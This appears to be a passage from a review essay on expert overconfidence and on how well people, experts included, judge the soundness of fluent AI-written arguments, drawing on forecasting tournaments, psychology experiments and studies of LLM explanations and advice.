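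The hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts in their own specialties. New Savanna's *"Foxes" are better at predicting the future than "hedgehogs"* (2019) quotes the journalist David Epstein, who adds that they got worse as they gained experience and credentials. His explanation is that the more a hedgehog knows, the more easily she can fit any event into her story.

Tetlock's figures on how the two groups changed their minds show how this could happen. He calculated how far each forecast's outcome ought to have shifted the forecaster's views under Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. LeCompte gives the results:

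| Style | Share of the prescribed shift after being right | Share of the prescribed shift after being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hedgehogs | 80% | 19% |
| Foxes | 60% | 59% |

Suppose that one success should raise a forecaster's belief in her theory by ten points and one failure should lower it by ten, so that one of each leaves it unchanged. A fox gains 6 points and loses 5.9, so she ends almost where she started. A hedgehog gains 8 and loses 1.9, so she ends about 6 points more confident in a theory that was right half the time. If this continues for years, feedback makes her more overconfident. This would happen even with prompt feedback, though long-range forecasts give her more ways to explain a failure away.

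Tetlock's experts defended failed forecasts by saying they were right but early, had nearly come true, or were the right mistake to make given the stakes. Some of these defences may have been fair. Tetlock tested them by adjusting the scores, for example by giving partial credit for near misses, and only implausibly large adjustments closed the gap between hedgehogs and foxes. Collins notes that almost no expert used the near-miss defence for a rival's forecast.

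In these results, experts are most overconfident when they use a single theory to predict the distant future of their own subject, which is probably the task they and everyone else think they are most qualified for. Leaving their field may matter less. A historian of Russia, for example, may predict Brazilian politics no worse than Russian politics. An editor who sends an AI system's twenty-year forecast to the leading specialist, and checks only that it falls within her field, will miss the risk that she is overconfident.

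It isn't clear how much of the problem is the forecasters' fault. Kahneman and Klein think long-range political forecasting is impossible, because history depends on accidents. They ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. But political events seem to offer some usable cues, though probably weaker ones at longer range, because foxes discriminated better than hedgehogs and statistical models beat them both. Either way, an expert who is as confident in a ten-year forecast as in a ten-month one is making a mistake.

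Tetlock's experts were making forecasts, not checking someone else's, but some of his findings bear on checking. Experts held new information to a lower standard when it fitted their views. Foxes admitted this reluctantly, whereas hedgehogs defended it. If experts treat AI arguments the same way, a hedgehog would easily accept a wrong argument for what she already believes and strongly resist a wrong argument against it.

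The foxes did worse than the hedgehogs when Tetlock asked some of his experts to break a question into many scenarios and give a probability to each. When the question was whether Canada would break up, the experts' probabilities added up to 1.0 for the simple version, as they should. For the detailed version they added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 among the foxes. LeCompte reports that imagining a scenario makes it seem more likely, and that the effect is stronger for experts than for dilettantes. When Tetlock then made the foxes adjust their probabilities to add up to 1, their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level. An AI system can write a dozen detailed scenarios in a minute, and a reviewer who considers each one seriously might come to think the outcome much more likely without having learned anything about it.

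### The persuasion tournament and forecasts of AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to test whether argument could bring two kinds of expert closer to agreement. The 169 participants were either specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, or "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate short-range predictions. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process with incentives to predict accurately and to write explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

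The organisers hoped that the specialists' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would combine into agreed estimates. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the two groups still disagreed on most of the risks after months of discussion, even with money on offer.

When two groups give very different probabilities for the same event, at least one of them is wrong, and neither seems to have treated the other's disagreement as strong evidence that it might be mistaken. This is consistent with overconfidence, but it could also be reasonable if each group had read the other's arguments closely and found them weak. The result suggests that experts with firm views are hard to persuade, which would protect them from bad AI arguments but also make them slow to accept good ones.

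Nobody will know for decades who was right about extinction, but 38 of the tournament's questions about nearer events had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists had been about equally accurate overall.

Both groups had underestimated AI. Three questions were about how well language models would score on the benchmark tests MATH (mathematics problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the actual results.

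| Benchmark | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

A missed forecast is a different error from a range that was too narrow, and only the narrow range shows overconfidence. Suppose two forecasters both expect a score of 50, and the actual score is 80. The first thought anything from 20 to 90 was possible, so she had allowed for a miss this large. The second was sure the score would fall between 45 and 55, so she was overconfident, although her best guess was no worse.

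The specialists look more like the first forecaster. They were too pessimistic about AI progress, but they did not rule out the actual results, giving them between a one-in-five and a two-in-five chance. The superforecasters' 7.2% and 9.3% look worse, but are hard to interpret on their own because a low probability can reflect honest uncertainty. Someone who spreads her probability evenly over ten bands of scores gives only 10% to the band that turns out to be right. Comparing the groups is safer, since they answered the same questions. On each benchmark, the specialists gave the actual result at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did.

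The same improvements in language models raised all three scores, so the results are closer to one surprise than to three. If they had been independent, the chance of all three happening would have been about 1 in 43 by the specialists' figures and 1 in 740 by the superforecasters'. Showing that forecasters' ranges are too narrow would take many ranges on largely unrelated questions, and a count of how many contained the true value.

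Tetlock's experts tended to predict too much change, while these forecasters predicted too little. A simple correction, such as telling experts to expect less change, would have helped the first group and hurt the second.

### Engineering estimates and what expertise buys

Kahneman and Klein count engineers among the professionals who know their limits. They observe that structural engineers know when to call in a chemical engineer, or a colleague who works with other materials, and they attribute this to standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. But an engineer who carefully refuses questions outside their field can still be too sure of a prediction well inside it.

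In Hynes and Vanmarcke (1976), prominent geotechnical engineers predicted how much more earth an embankment built on soft clay could bear before it failed. Each also gave a range that they thought had an even chance of containing the answer. When the embankment was loaded until it failed, the answer lay outside every range. These misses were not independent, since all the engineers were predicting the same embankment and anything unusual about its clay would have misled them all. Still, the task was within their field, as embankments are a central part of a geotechnical engineer's work.

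The problem is probably that engineers rarely see the failures they predict. They design embankments not to fail, and an embankment that stands for fifty years doesn't show whether it would have failed under 10% more load or three times as much. The engineer in the earlier example, who estimated that a seal would fail once in 10,000 uses, has the same problem. If she is right, there is a 99% chance that the first hundred uses will pass without a failure. If the seal actually fails once in 1,000 uses, the chance is still 90%. She can therefore learn almost nothing from a hundred successes about which rate is correct, although they may well make her feel surer. She would need about 30,000 uses without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is no worse than she claimed.

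The risk analyst Roger Cooke found a way to check experts whose real predictions can't be checked. His panels also answer questions from their field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn, and he scores the ranges they give. Lin and Bier (2008) analysed a large collection of 90% ranges from these panels and found that they contained the true value less than 90% of the time. The shortfall varied between studies, so an average for "experts" would be a poor guide to any particular panel.

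Software development is a useful comparison because programmers usually learn within months how long a job took. But Magne Jørgensen, who has spent many years studying their estimates, found that developers' 90% ranges also contain the true figure much less than 90% of the time. Learning the outcome quickly does not seem to be enough to make the ranges accurate. One possible reason is that developers never count how often their ranges were right. Jørgensen has raised another, which is that clients and managers tend to read a wide range as a sign of incompetence. A developer who gives honest ranges may therefore lose work to one who gives narrower ranges.

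McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) asked information technology professionals and university students to give 90% ranges for quantities related to the technology industry and to the students' university. Each group was therefore expert on one subject and novice on the other. The experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth, which made them more likely to contain it, but they were also narrower, which made them less likely to. The two effects roughly cancelled out, leaving experts and novices about equally overconfident.

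To see how this can happen, suppose that a specialist's errors in estimating some quantity are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 units, that a novice's are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20, and that each thinks their own errors are half as large as they are.

| | Typical error | Typical error they assume | Stated 90% range | How often it holds the truth | Range that would hold it 90% of the time |
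|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 20 | 10 | ±16 | 59% | ±33 |
| Specialist | 10 | 5 | ±8 | 59% | ±16 |

The specialist's ranges miss the true value as often as the novice's, but they are still more useful because her estimates are twice as close. She is therefore the better source for a single best guess. Her range is no more reliable than the novice's as a guide to how wrong that guess might be, but she could fix this by doubling its width. In this example, it would then be as wide as the novice's original range, but around a better estimate.

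When a specialist checks an AI system's estimate, her own range acts as a filter. Suppose the true value is 100, her estimate is 110 and her stated range is 102 to 118. An AI argument that arrives at 100 will look wrong to her, and one that arrives at 115 will look fine. A range that is too narrow makes her reject more answers, both correct and wrong. If it is centred in the wrong place, it lets through wrong answers that share her error. Doubling its width to 94 to 126 would let the correct answer through, along with many more wrong ones, which she would have to catch by finding the flaw in the reasoning.

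## Questions just outside the expert's field

Tetlock's experts forecast about as well outside their specialty as inside it, but political forecasting takes much the same skills for any country. Other questions just outside an expert's field depend on something the expert never learned. A cardiologist checking an AI argument about a drug's effect on the kidneys may work with kidney specialists every week and still not know which studies those specialists have stopped trusting. If she realises that she doesn't know enough to judge the argument, she can ask one of them. Psychologists have studied whether people realise this, though mostly with students and members of the public.

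### Feeling like an expert

*When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2015) tested whether people who think they know a subject also claim to know things in it that don't exist. People rated their own knowledge of personal finance and then said how well they knew a list of financial terms, some of which the researchers had invented, such as "pre-rated stocks". The more people thought they knew about finance, the more they claimed to know about the invented terms, even after the researchers controlled for people's actual knowledge.

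Another study covered several subjects and found that people who thought they knew biology, for example, overclaimed in biology in particular. This suggests that the link between perceived knowledge and overclaiming is not just due to some people giving themselves high marks for everything. Warning people that some of the terms were fictitious did not weaken the link. In the last experiment, Atir and colleagues gave people either an easy or a difficult geography quiz. Those who took the easy one felt better at geography and were more likely to say they knew places that do not exist. This is the best evidence that feeling like an expert causes the false claims.

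The result about separate subjects suggests that people feel false familiarity with whatever they consider part of their subject, which may include topics they don't know. A cardiologist who thinks of her subject as medicine may therefore be less careful with the kidney argument than one who thinks of it as the heart.

The studies in the 2015 paper measured how expert people felt they were. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, therefore went further than the evidence when it took the paper to show that experts can struggle to recognise when they are out of their depth. *Does Expertise Protect Against Overclaiming False Knowledge?* (2024), by the same three researchers, looked at real expertise. It found that people who knew more about a subject claimed less knowledge of invented terms in it, although the protection was modest.

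Fisher and Keil (2016), in *The Curse of Expertise*, studied a different kind of overestimate. They had people rate how well they could explain something, write a full explanation, and then reconsider how well they understood it. Those who then judged their understanding to be lower had overrated themselves at first. People with more education judged themselves accurately on topics that were only familiar to them, but they too overrated their understanding of topics related to their college major.

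This was their own subject rather than a neighbouring one, but the two can be hard to tell apart later in life, because a neighbouring field is often one that an expert studied years ago and then left. The mathematician in the opening example half remembers the argument from graduate school, and she may remember having understood it without noticing how much she has forgotten. Forgetting of this kind could plausibly explain the result, but a college major is far less than a career, and explaining something from memory is harder than checking an explanation on the page. Psychologists have known since 2002 that trying to explain something lowers people's estimate of how well they understand it. There is far less evidence for the contrast between familiar topics and studied ones.

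### A meaningless equation

Kimmo Eriksson moved from pure mathematics to social science mid-career and suspected that his new colleagues were too impressed by equations. For *The nonsense math effect* (2012), he recruited 200 American adults online who said they had a postgraduate degree and had read research reports. Each read the abstracts of two published papers, one about food sharing among the Meriam people of the Torres Strait and one about how a prison record affects job applicants. They rated the quality of each paper's research from 0 to 100.

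Eriksson had added a sentence to one of the two abstracts, chosen at random. The sentence presented a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract concerned sequential effects, and the equation's symbols did not correspond to anything in either study.

The table shows how many points higher people rated the abstract with the equation than the one without it. The ranges are 95% intervals calculated from Eriksson's averages and standard deviations.

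| Field of degree | People | Average advantage | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 | −6 to 3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −6 to 12 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2 to 11 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5 to 22 |

The equation impressed graduates in the humanities, the social sciences and fields such as education, but not graduates in mathematics, science and technology. Eriksson also counts medicine among the unaffected fields, but 16 medical graduates are too few to tell. People who had read more than 100 research reports favoured the equation at least as much as those who had read between 10 and 100.

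The abstracts were about anthropology and sociology, so the social scientists were closer to the subject than the mathematicians and engineers were, but they probably lacked the skill to see that the equation was nonsense. An argument mostly within a reader's field can therefore include a sentence that falls outside it. Eriksson notes, however, that he did not test this explanation, and that the groups may have differed in something other than mathematical training.

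The participants also weren't experts. Most had a master's degree rather than a doctorate, and each earned 50 cents for about five minutes' work. The paper reports only one experiment, which used one equation, so support for its finding has to come mostly from studies of other kinds of borrowed jargon.

### Irrelevant neuroscience

Most of those studies follow *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Keil and colleagues, 2008), which described 18 psychological findings and gave either a good or a bad explanation for each. One finding was the "curse of knowledge": people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, which restates the finding. Some versions also included a claim that brain scans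 linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe, which adds nothing to either explanation.

Participants (81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts) rated how satisfying each explanation was, from −3 to +3. All three groups preferred the good explanations. The irrelevant neuroscience made the bad explanations more satisfying to the novices and students, but not to the experts, who found good explanations less satisfying when they contained it.

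The students' partial knowledge therefore didn't protect them. There is no sign that it made them worse judges than the novices, but the study was poorly suited to detecting such a difference, because the class was small and its members saw both kinds of explanation, while each novice saw only one. Discover's *Critiquing a Classic* adds that the three groups may have differed in more than their knowledge of neuroscience. It puts the effect at about one point on the seven-point scale and questions whether that is a lot.

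The basic effect in laypeople, that irrelevant neuroscience makes explanations seem better, has held up fairly well. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) found it in a study of 385 college students across four experiments. Adding brain images to the text did not strengthen the effect. According to The Psychologist, irrelevant social science did not improve the ratings, so the effect was not just due to longer explanations. Students with better analytical skills were as susceptible as the rest. A 2024 meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin, covering 60 experiments and about 13,800 people, found a mild but reliable effect among laypeople.

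Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, give the best evidence on partial knowledge. They sorted 430 people into six levels of expertise and had them rate explanations online, using lightly edited versions of the 2008 materials. The last column of the table, calculated from the coefficients of their statistical model, gives the factor by which the neuroscience sentence multiplied the odds of a higher rating. A figure above 1 means the sentence made a higher rating more likely.

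| Level of expertise | People | Effect on the odds of a higher rating |
|---|---|---|
| No high school diploma | 37 | × 2.7 |
| High school diploma | 124 | × 2.0 |
| General university degree | 112 | × 1.5 |
| Degree in natural sciences | 73 | × 1.1 |
| PhD in neuroscience or a related field | 33 | × 0.8 |
| Postdoc, lecturer or professor in such a field | 51 | × 0.6 |

On these figures, a little knowledge protects people slightly against this particular trick, and a science degree protects them almost completely. However, the model assumes a steady trend across the six levels, so it could not have shown a peak in the middle. The researchers say they saw no sign in their plots that this assumption was badly wrong.

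Expertise did not clearly help people with the more important task of telling real explanations from restatements. On average, people rated the good explanations 0.89 and the bad ones 0.20, and Väth and colleagues found no significant evidence that the gap grew with expertise. Some academics with years of experience gave a restatement 2 or 3 points out of a possible 3. But in *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, 2019), experts separated the two much better, rating good explanations 1.53 and bad ones −0.66 on average. If Väth and colleagues are right, an expert can resist impressive jargon and still accept an argument that explains nothing.

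The wording also affects the ratings. For fifteen years, Julia Fischer, the senior researcher on Väth's team, used the "curse of knowledge" example in a class for biology and biochemistry students. The team analysed ratings from 887 of them. Adding the brain-scan sentence lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28, while the bad explanation's rating stayed near zero. Results varied a lot from year to year, and the pattern became clear only after about 400 students. In the online study, ratings differed about as much between the 18 findings as between good and bad explanations.

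The effect may not extend to other sciences. Earlier research had found that people prefer explanations with irrelevant jargon from a more basic science, such as chemistry in a biological explanation. In *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce this in three preregistered online experiments, using similar and sometimes identical materials, and failed each time. They suggest that the effect may be weaker than researchers thought, or may be changing over time. Eriksson's equation is also jargon from another discipline, so this failure is a reason to be cautious about his result too.

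### Epistemic trespassing

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls judging matters outside one's expertise "epistemic trespassing". In his account, experts have enough evidence to answer their field's questions and enough skill to interpret it well. Trespassers are competent in one field but pass judgement in another where they lack the evidence, the skill or both. One of his examples in *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018) is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace. Pauling later promoted huge doses of vitamin C for colds and cancer, and when medical researchers found that they didn't work, he accused them of fraud and careless science.

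Pauling's trespassing was easy to see, but trespassing is much harder to notice on what Ballantyne calls hybridized questions, which need evidence or skills from more than one field. One example is what caused the extinction that ended the Cretaceous period. Palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers can each reasonably think of this question as their own, but each lacks some of the evidence or skills needed to answer it.

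Ballantyne argues that experts who realise they are trespassing on another field should lower their confidence unless they have a good defence. Possible defences are that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, that their own evidence settles the question, or that their skills carry over. He thinks these defences are rarely available. It is hard to know that a field has nothing relevant to offer without knowing the field, and if an outsider's evidence settled a question, it would be odd for the specialists to still be arguing about it.

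The third defence depends on how well skills transfer. Ballantyne describes a study in which historians and high school students tried to explain the Battle of Lexington, from the American Revolution, using fragmentary and conflicting documents. Specialists in American history did best, historians of other subjects came next, and the students did worst. The other historians knew how to weigh a witness's motives, which helped them with an unfamiliar war. Skills can also transfer when they shouldn't. In another study, researchers told middle school students that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. About three-quarters gave a number, and one fifth-grader explained that he only had to add. An expert can make a subtler version of this mistake by applying her own field's tests to an argument that needs different ones.

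Critics think Ballantyne understates the benefits of crossing fields. The economist Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, complains that Ballantyne considers excuses for trespassing but not the good it might do. Smith also asks who gets to decide which group of people owns a question. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers admit. But they think that to justify trespassing, an outsider also has to know whom to defer to and how, which means taking the specialists' opinions and the state of their debates very seriously.

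The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Ballantyne suspects that nobody can answer most important questions without trespassing. He objects mainly to confident opinions, not to investigating. He recommends that experts learn the other field, give firm answers only to the parts of a question that fall within their own, or work with someone from the other field who can test their conclusions. The two sides still disagree about how far skills carry over. Several of Ballantyne's examples of failed transfer involve children or brain-teasers, which may be weak evidence about professionals. The historians are a better guide, and their example suggests that competence falls off gradually outside a field.

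### A reader of AI text

None of these experiments used text from an AI system, and none counted how often people accepted wrong arguments. The researchers measured familiarity, self-assessment or ratings of quality, and Eriksson and Weisberg's team each added sentences that were irrelevant rather than false. But if the results carry over, we can make some predictions about people who check AI arguments.

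Experts are probably most likely to accept a wrong argument when it is in their own field but depends on a step from another. A sociologist might accept a statistical model that a statistician would reject at once, while the statistician might miss a mistake about how prisons work. If Eriksson's result about experienced readers is right, years of reading papers would not help the sociologist much.

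Invented material should be more convincing to people who think they know the subject well. Some AI arguments in the second First Proof round miscited papers. A referee who considers herself well read might see such a citation and feel that she remembers a theorem that nobody has proved. Reading several easy arguments first could strengthen that feeling, as the easy quiz did for geography.

Impressive jargon would probably have a modest effect and matter mainly in borderline cases. Suppose a reader's ratings of wrong arguments are normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, and she accepts any she rates above 70. She accepts about 16% of them. If jargon raises her ratings by 6.6 points, as the equation did for graduates in the humanities and social sciences, she accepts about 25%.

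These studies do not suggest that people just outside a field are easier to fool than complete outsiders. In Väth's data, susceptibility to jargon fell steadily as knowledge rose, so complete outsiders would accept wrong arguments most often. But complete outsiders seldom review technical arguments, while the sociologist would probably agree to review the statistical model because the paper is about sociology.

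## How a fluent AI argument raises confidence without raising accuracy

A sociologist reviewing a statistical model has to decide when she has checked it enough. There is no rule for this, so she will probably stop when the argument feels right. Good writing can make it feel right whether or not the model is sound. Psychologists have studied the two steps by which this might happen, mostly in separate experiments.

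First, people take ease of reading as a sign of truth. In 1999, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background, and people were more likely to call the easy ones true. Repetition has a similar effect, probably because a statement is easier to take in the second time. The habit is often sensible, since claims that fit what people already know are also easier to follow.

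The second step is that people stop looking for errors once an answer feels right. Valerie Thompson and colleagues (2011) asked people to give the first answer that came to mind on a reasoning problem, rate how right it felt, and then take as long as they liked to reconsider. Faster answers felt more right, and the more right an answer felt, the less time people spent reconsidering it. Rakefet Ackerman and Thompson later built this into a general account, in which people track their confidence as they work and stop when it is high enough to satisfy them.

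On this account, a reviewer needs fewer readings of a well-written argument before she feels confident enough to stop. Suppose each careful reading gives her a 30% chance of noticing a particular flaw. She would miss it 70% of the time after one reading and 34% of the time after three. If good prose makes her stop after the first reading instead of the third, she will accept about twice as many arguments with that kind of flaw, and she will feel just as sure of each one.

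One weak point in this account is that difficulty doesn't seem to make people think harder, as it should if ease makes them stop early. A 2007 experiment found that people solved trick questions better in a hard-to-read font, but the benefit disappeared when Andrew Meyer and colleagues combined 17 such studies in 2015. The experiments on ease also used single statements and short puzzles, so they don't show how much less time people spend checking a twenty-page proof when it is well written.

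### Why polish is weaker evidence in LLM text

Polished human writing is evidence of knowledge because it is hard to write that way about something you don't understand. An author who doesn't understand a step tends to write it clumsily or change notation halfway through. Suppose 60% of the arguments an editor receives are sound, and 80% of the sound ones are polished but only 20% of the unsound ones are. Of every 100 arguments, 48 are polished and sound and 8 are polished and unsound, so a polished argument has an 86% chance of being sound.

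LLMs learn from large amounts of well-written text, and their developers then train them further on responses that people rate highly, so their prose tends to stay fluent even when their answers are wrong. If 60% of an AI system's arguments are sound, and it produces polished text for 95% of its sound arguments and 95% of its unsound ones, a polished argument still has a 60% chance of being sound. A reader who keeps treating polish as a sign of soundness will be 86% sure of it, which makes her 26 percentage points overconfident.

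Readers can still find clues in the writing. The First Proof referees noticed that the arguments gave less detail at the hardest steps, but to notice this they had to know which steps were hard.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people can judge from an LLM's prose whether its answers are right. They recruited 301 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and most had no special knowledge of the question topics. Each person read an LLM's answers to 40 questions, usually with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal probability for each answer, which users don't normally see.

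For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's internal probability was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time, depending on the model and the type of question. People who read the model's ordinary explanations rated the right one as more likely to be correct only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities therefore held a good deal of information that readers could not get from the text.

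People did lower their estimates when an explanation opened with "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a system whose stated doubt matched its internal probability, by keeping only the responses in which the two matched. With these responses, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers did not improve, because they rarely knew enough to replace a doubtful answer with a correct one. A reviewer who doubts an argument can send it to someone else without knowing the correct answer herself.

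### Longer explanations and persuasive ones

The same team also varied the length of the explanations. Long ones typically had 64 to 115 words and short ones 24 to 34. Some replies gave only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was. People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident in answers with long ones. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they rated the right answer as more likely to be correct 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with none.

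A specialist might have used the extra sentences to find the mistake, but most of these participants could not. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, are also old now.

Confidence can rise sharply with little gain in accuracy, even when a model is explaining its own behaviour. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without its explanation of an earlier answer and then with it. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference that chance could easily produce with 700 questions.

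Clarifying questions before an answer can have a similar effect. According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), people accepted more of an LLM's responses if it had first asked them such questions. On a scale of 0 to 100, their confidence in using a response unchanged rose from 69.8 to 78.1 for correct responses and from 56.8 to 63.1 for flawed ones. People distinguished the two about as well with the questions as without them, so the questions seem to have made them more trusting in general. The 6-point rise for flawed responses is uncertain on its own because the figures varied so much between people.

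In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 Prolific participants to guess either whether a student had passed a class or whether an adult earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. Three of the four groups also read an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

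The explanations made no detectable difference to accuracy. People who read the neutral explanation followed the prediction more often than people who saw only the prediction. The mildly persuasive explanation had a similar but less certain effect, and the extremely persuasive one had a smaller effect, perhaps because people found it hard to believe. Being wary of persuasive language would therefore not have alerted readers to the most influential explanation, which was the neutral one.

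People can follow a fairly good adviser more often and still not become more accurate. Suppose the adviser chooses between two options and is right 70% of the time, and an explanation makes people follow both its right and its wrong predictions 5 percentage points more often. They gain 3.5 points on the cases where the adviser is right and lose 1.5 on the rest, for a net gain of 2, which a study of this size could easily miss. The gain disappears if reliance on wrong predictions rises a little more than twice as fast as reliance on right ones. In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. They did not find that explanations changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy, so this is evidence about reliance only.

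### Persuasive explanations for wrong answers

Two other studies attached explanations to answers the researchers knew were wrong. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, showed 205 people from a US university and an online work site 40 exam-style questions, each with an AI answer and an explanation. Thirty of the answers were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating.

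In about 65% of cases, people based their trust on the explanation itself. Their average trust was 4.59 for right answers and 4.53 for wrong ones, so they could not tell the two apart. When people relied on what they already knew, trust was 5.76 for right answers and 4.47 for wrong ones.

The first comparison probably makes readers look worse at judging answers than they were. A reader who recognises a wrong answer will tend to credit her own knowledge, so the cases she attributes to the explanation are those where she had little else to go on. Across all tasks, people trusted right answers about 0.4 points more than wrong ones. Fan and colleagues had also discarded the least convincing explanations beforehand.

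The results by difficulty are more informative about the edge of competence. On easy questions, people trusted right answers much more than wrong ones (4.98 versus 3.69). On the hardest questions, they trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. We would expect this if people rely on the quality of the explanation when they don't know enough to judge the answer themselves. But the participants were not professionals, and the hard questions were probably well beyond what most of them knew.

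Common-sense questions avoid that problem because nearly everyone is competent to answer them. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,000 judgements from Prolific participants on questions such as where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. Participants read an argument by GPT-4o about each suggested answer, then rated how plausible the answer was from 1 to 5.

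Reading an argument for an answer raised people's ratings of wrong answers by almost half a point. It lowered their ratings of right answers, by 0.26 points on one set of questions and 0.44 on the other. The researchers suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people doubt that it is obvious. The gap between the ratings of right and wrong answers shrank from 1.8 to 1.9 points before people read any argument to about 1.0 afterwards. Showing arguments for and against together also lowered the ratings of right answers. Competence therefore did not fully protect people here, although these questions have no strict proof and a clever argument can always describe circumstances in which an odd answer is true.

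### When an explanation does help

Explanations sometimes make people much more accurate. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gave people questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, along with answers from an AI model that was right 60% of the time. People who saw only the model's answer got 48.5% right, fewer than the model alone. Those who also read an LLM's explanation got 72.5% right, compared with 55.5% for explanations by human experts.

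Most of this gain, at least 15 of the 24 points, came from people accepting more of the model's correct answers, and the rest came from catching its errors. People with LLM explanations corrected fewer than half of the model's wrong answers, so they must have agreed with more than 87% of its right answers to reach 72.5% accuracy overall. People who saw the answer alone agreed with 62.5% of the right answers.

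This result may differ from the earlier ones because readers could check more of the explanation for themselves. An LSAT reasoning question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each sentence of the explanation with the question. An explanation of whether a particular student passed can't be checked this way. Similarly, Fan and colleagues report that people trusted wrong answers less than right ones in mathematics, logic and law, but more in medicine and business. A referee can check a proof that spells out every step much as a reader checks the LSAT explanation, but if the proof appeals to "standard arguments", she has to supply the facts herself.

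Explanations do not always raise confidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared two kinds of explanation with none, in three groups totalling about 200 people. Average confidence was 5.78 out of 7 with no explanation, 5.78 with one kind and 5.70 with the other. People were nearly as confident when the AI's advice was wrong as when it was right, so the advice alone may have been enough to make them confident. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checking factual claims were more than 60% confident on average in their wrong judgements. They were less confident with an LLM's explanation than with passages from a search, which suggests that seeing a source can reassure people more than reading an argument.

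### Wrong advice and the loss of "I don't know"

A reviewer who can't judge an argument should say so. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice makes people less likely to admit that they don't know. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 Prolific participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon. Participants could always decline to answer. Some could also consult an LLM, and the researchers had chosen questions that it nearly always got wrong.

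In the first experiment, participants without the LLM declined 36% of the questions, and those who could consult it declined 6%. The next table shows the results of three later experiments for participants who had no money at stake. In the last of these, the advice appeared automatically. The share of wrong answers is 100% minus the shares of correct answers and declined questions.

| Experiment | AI advice | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
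|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | No | 17% | 28% | 55% |
| Study 2 | Yes | 1% | 10% | 89% |
| Study 3 | No | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| Study 3 | Yes | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| Study 4 | No | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| Study 4 | Yes | 1% | 7% | 92% |

Across the three experiments, accuracy fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. In Study 3, the advice raised the share of wrong answers by 47 percentage points. Of that increase, 30 points came from people who would otherwise have declined to answer and 17 from people who would otherwise have been right.

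Study 2 also recorded confidence. Without advice, it averaged 29.6 out of 100, almost the same as the proportion of right answers. With advice, it averaged 75.9, although only 10% of the answers were right. People who had been well calibrated became overconfident by about 66 points.

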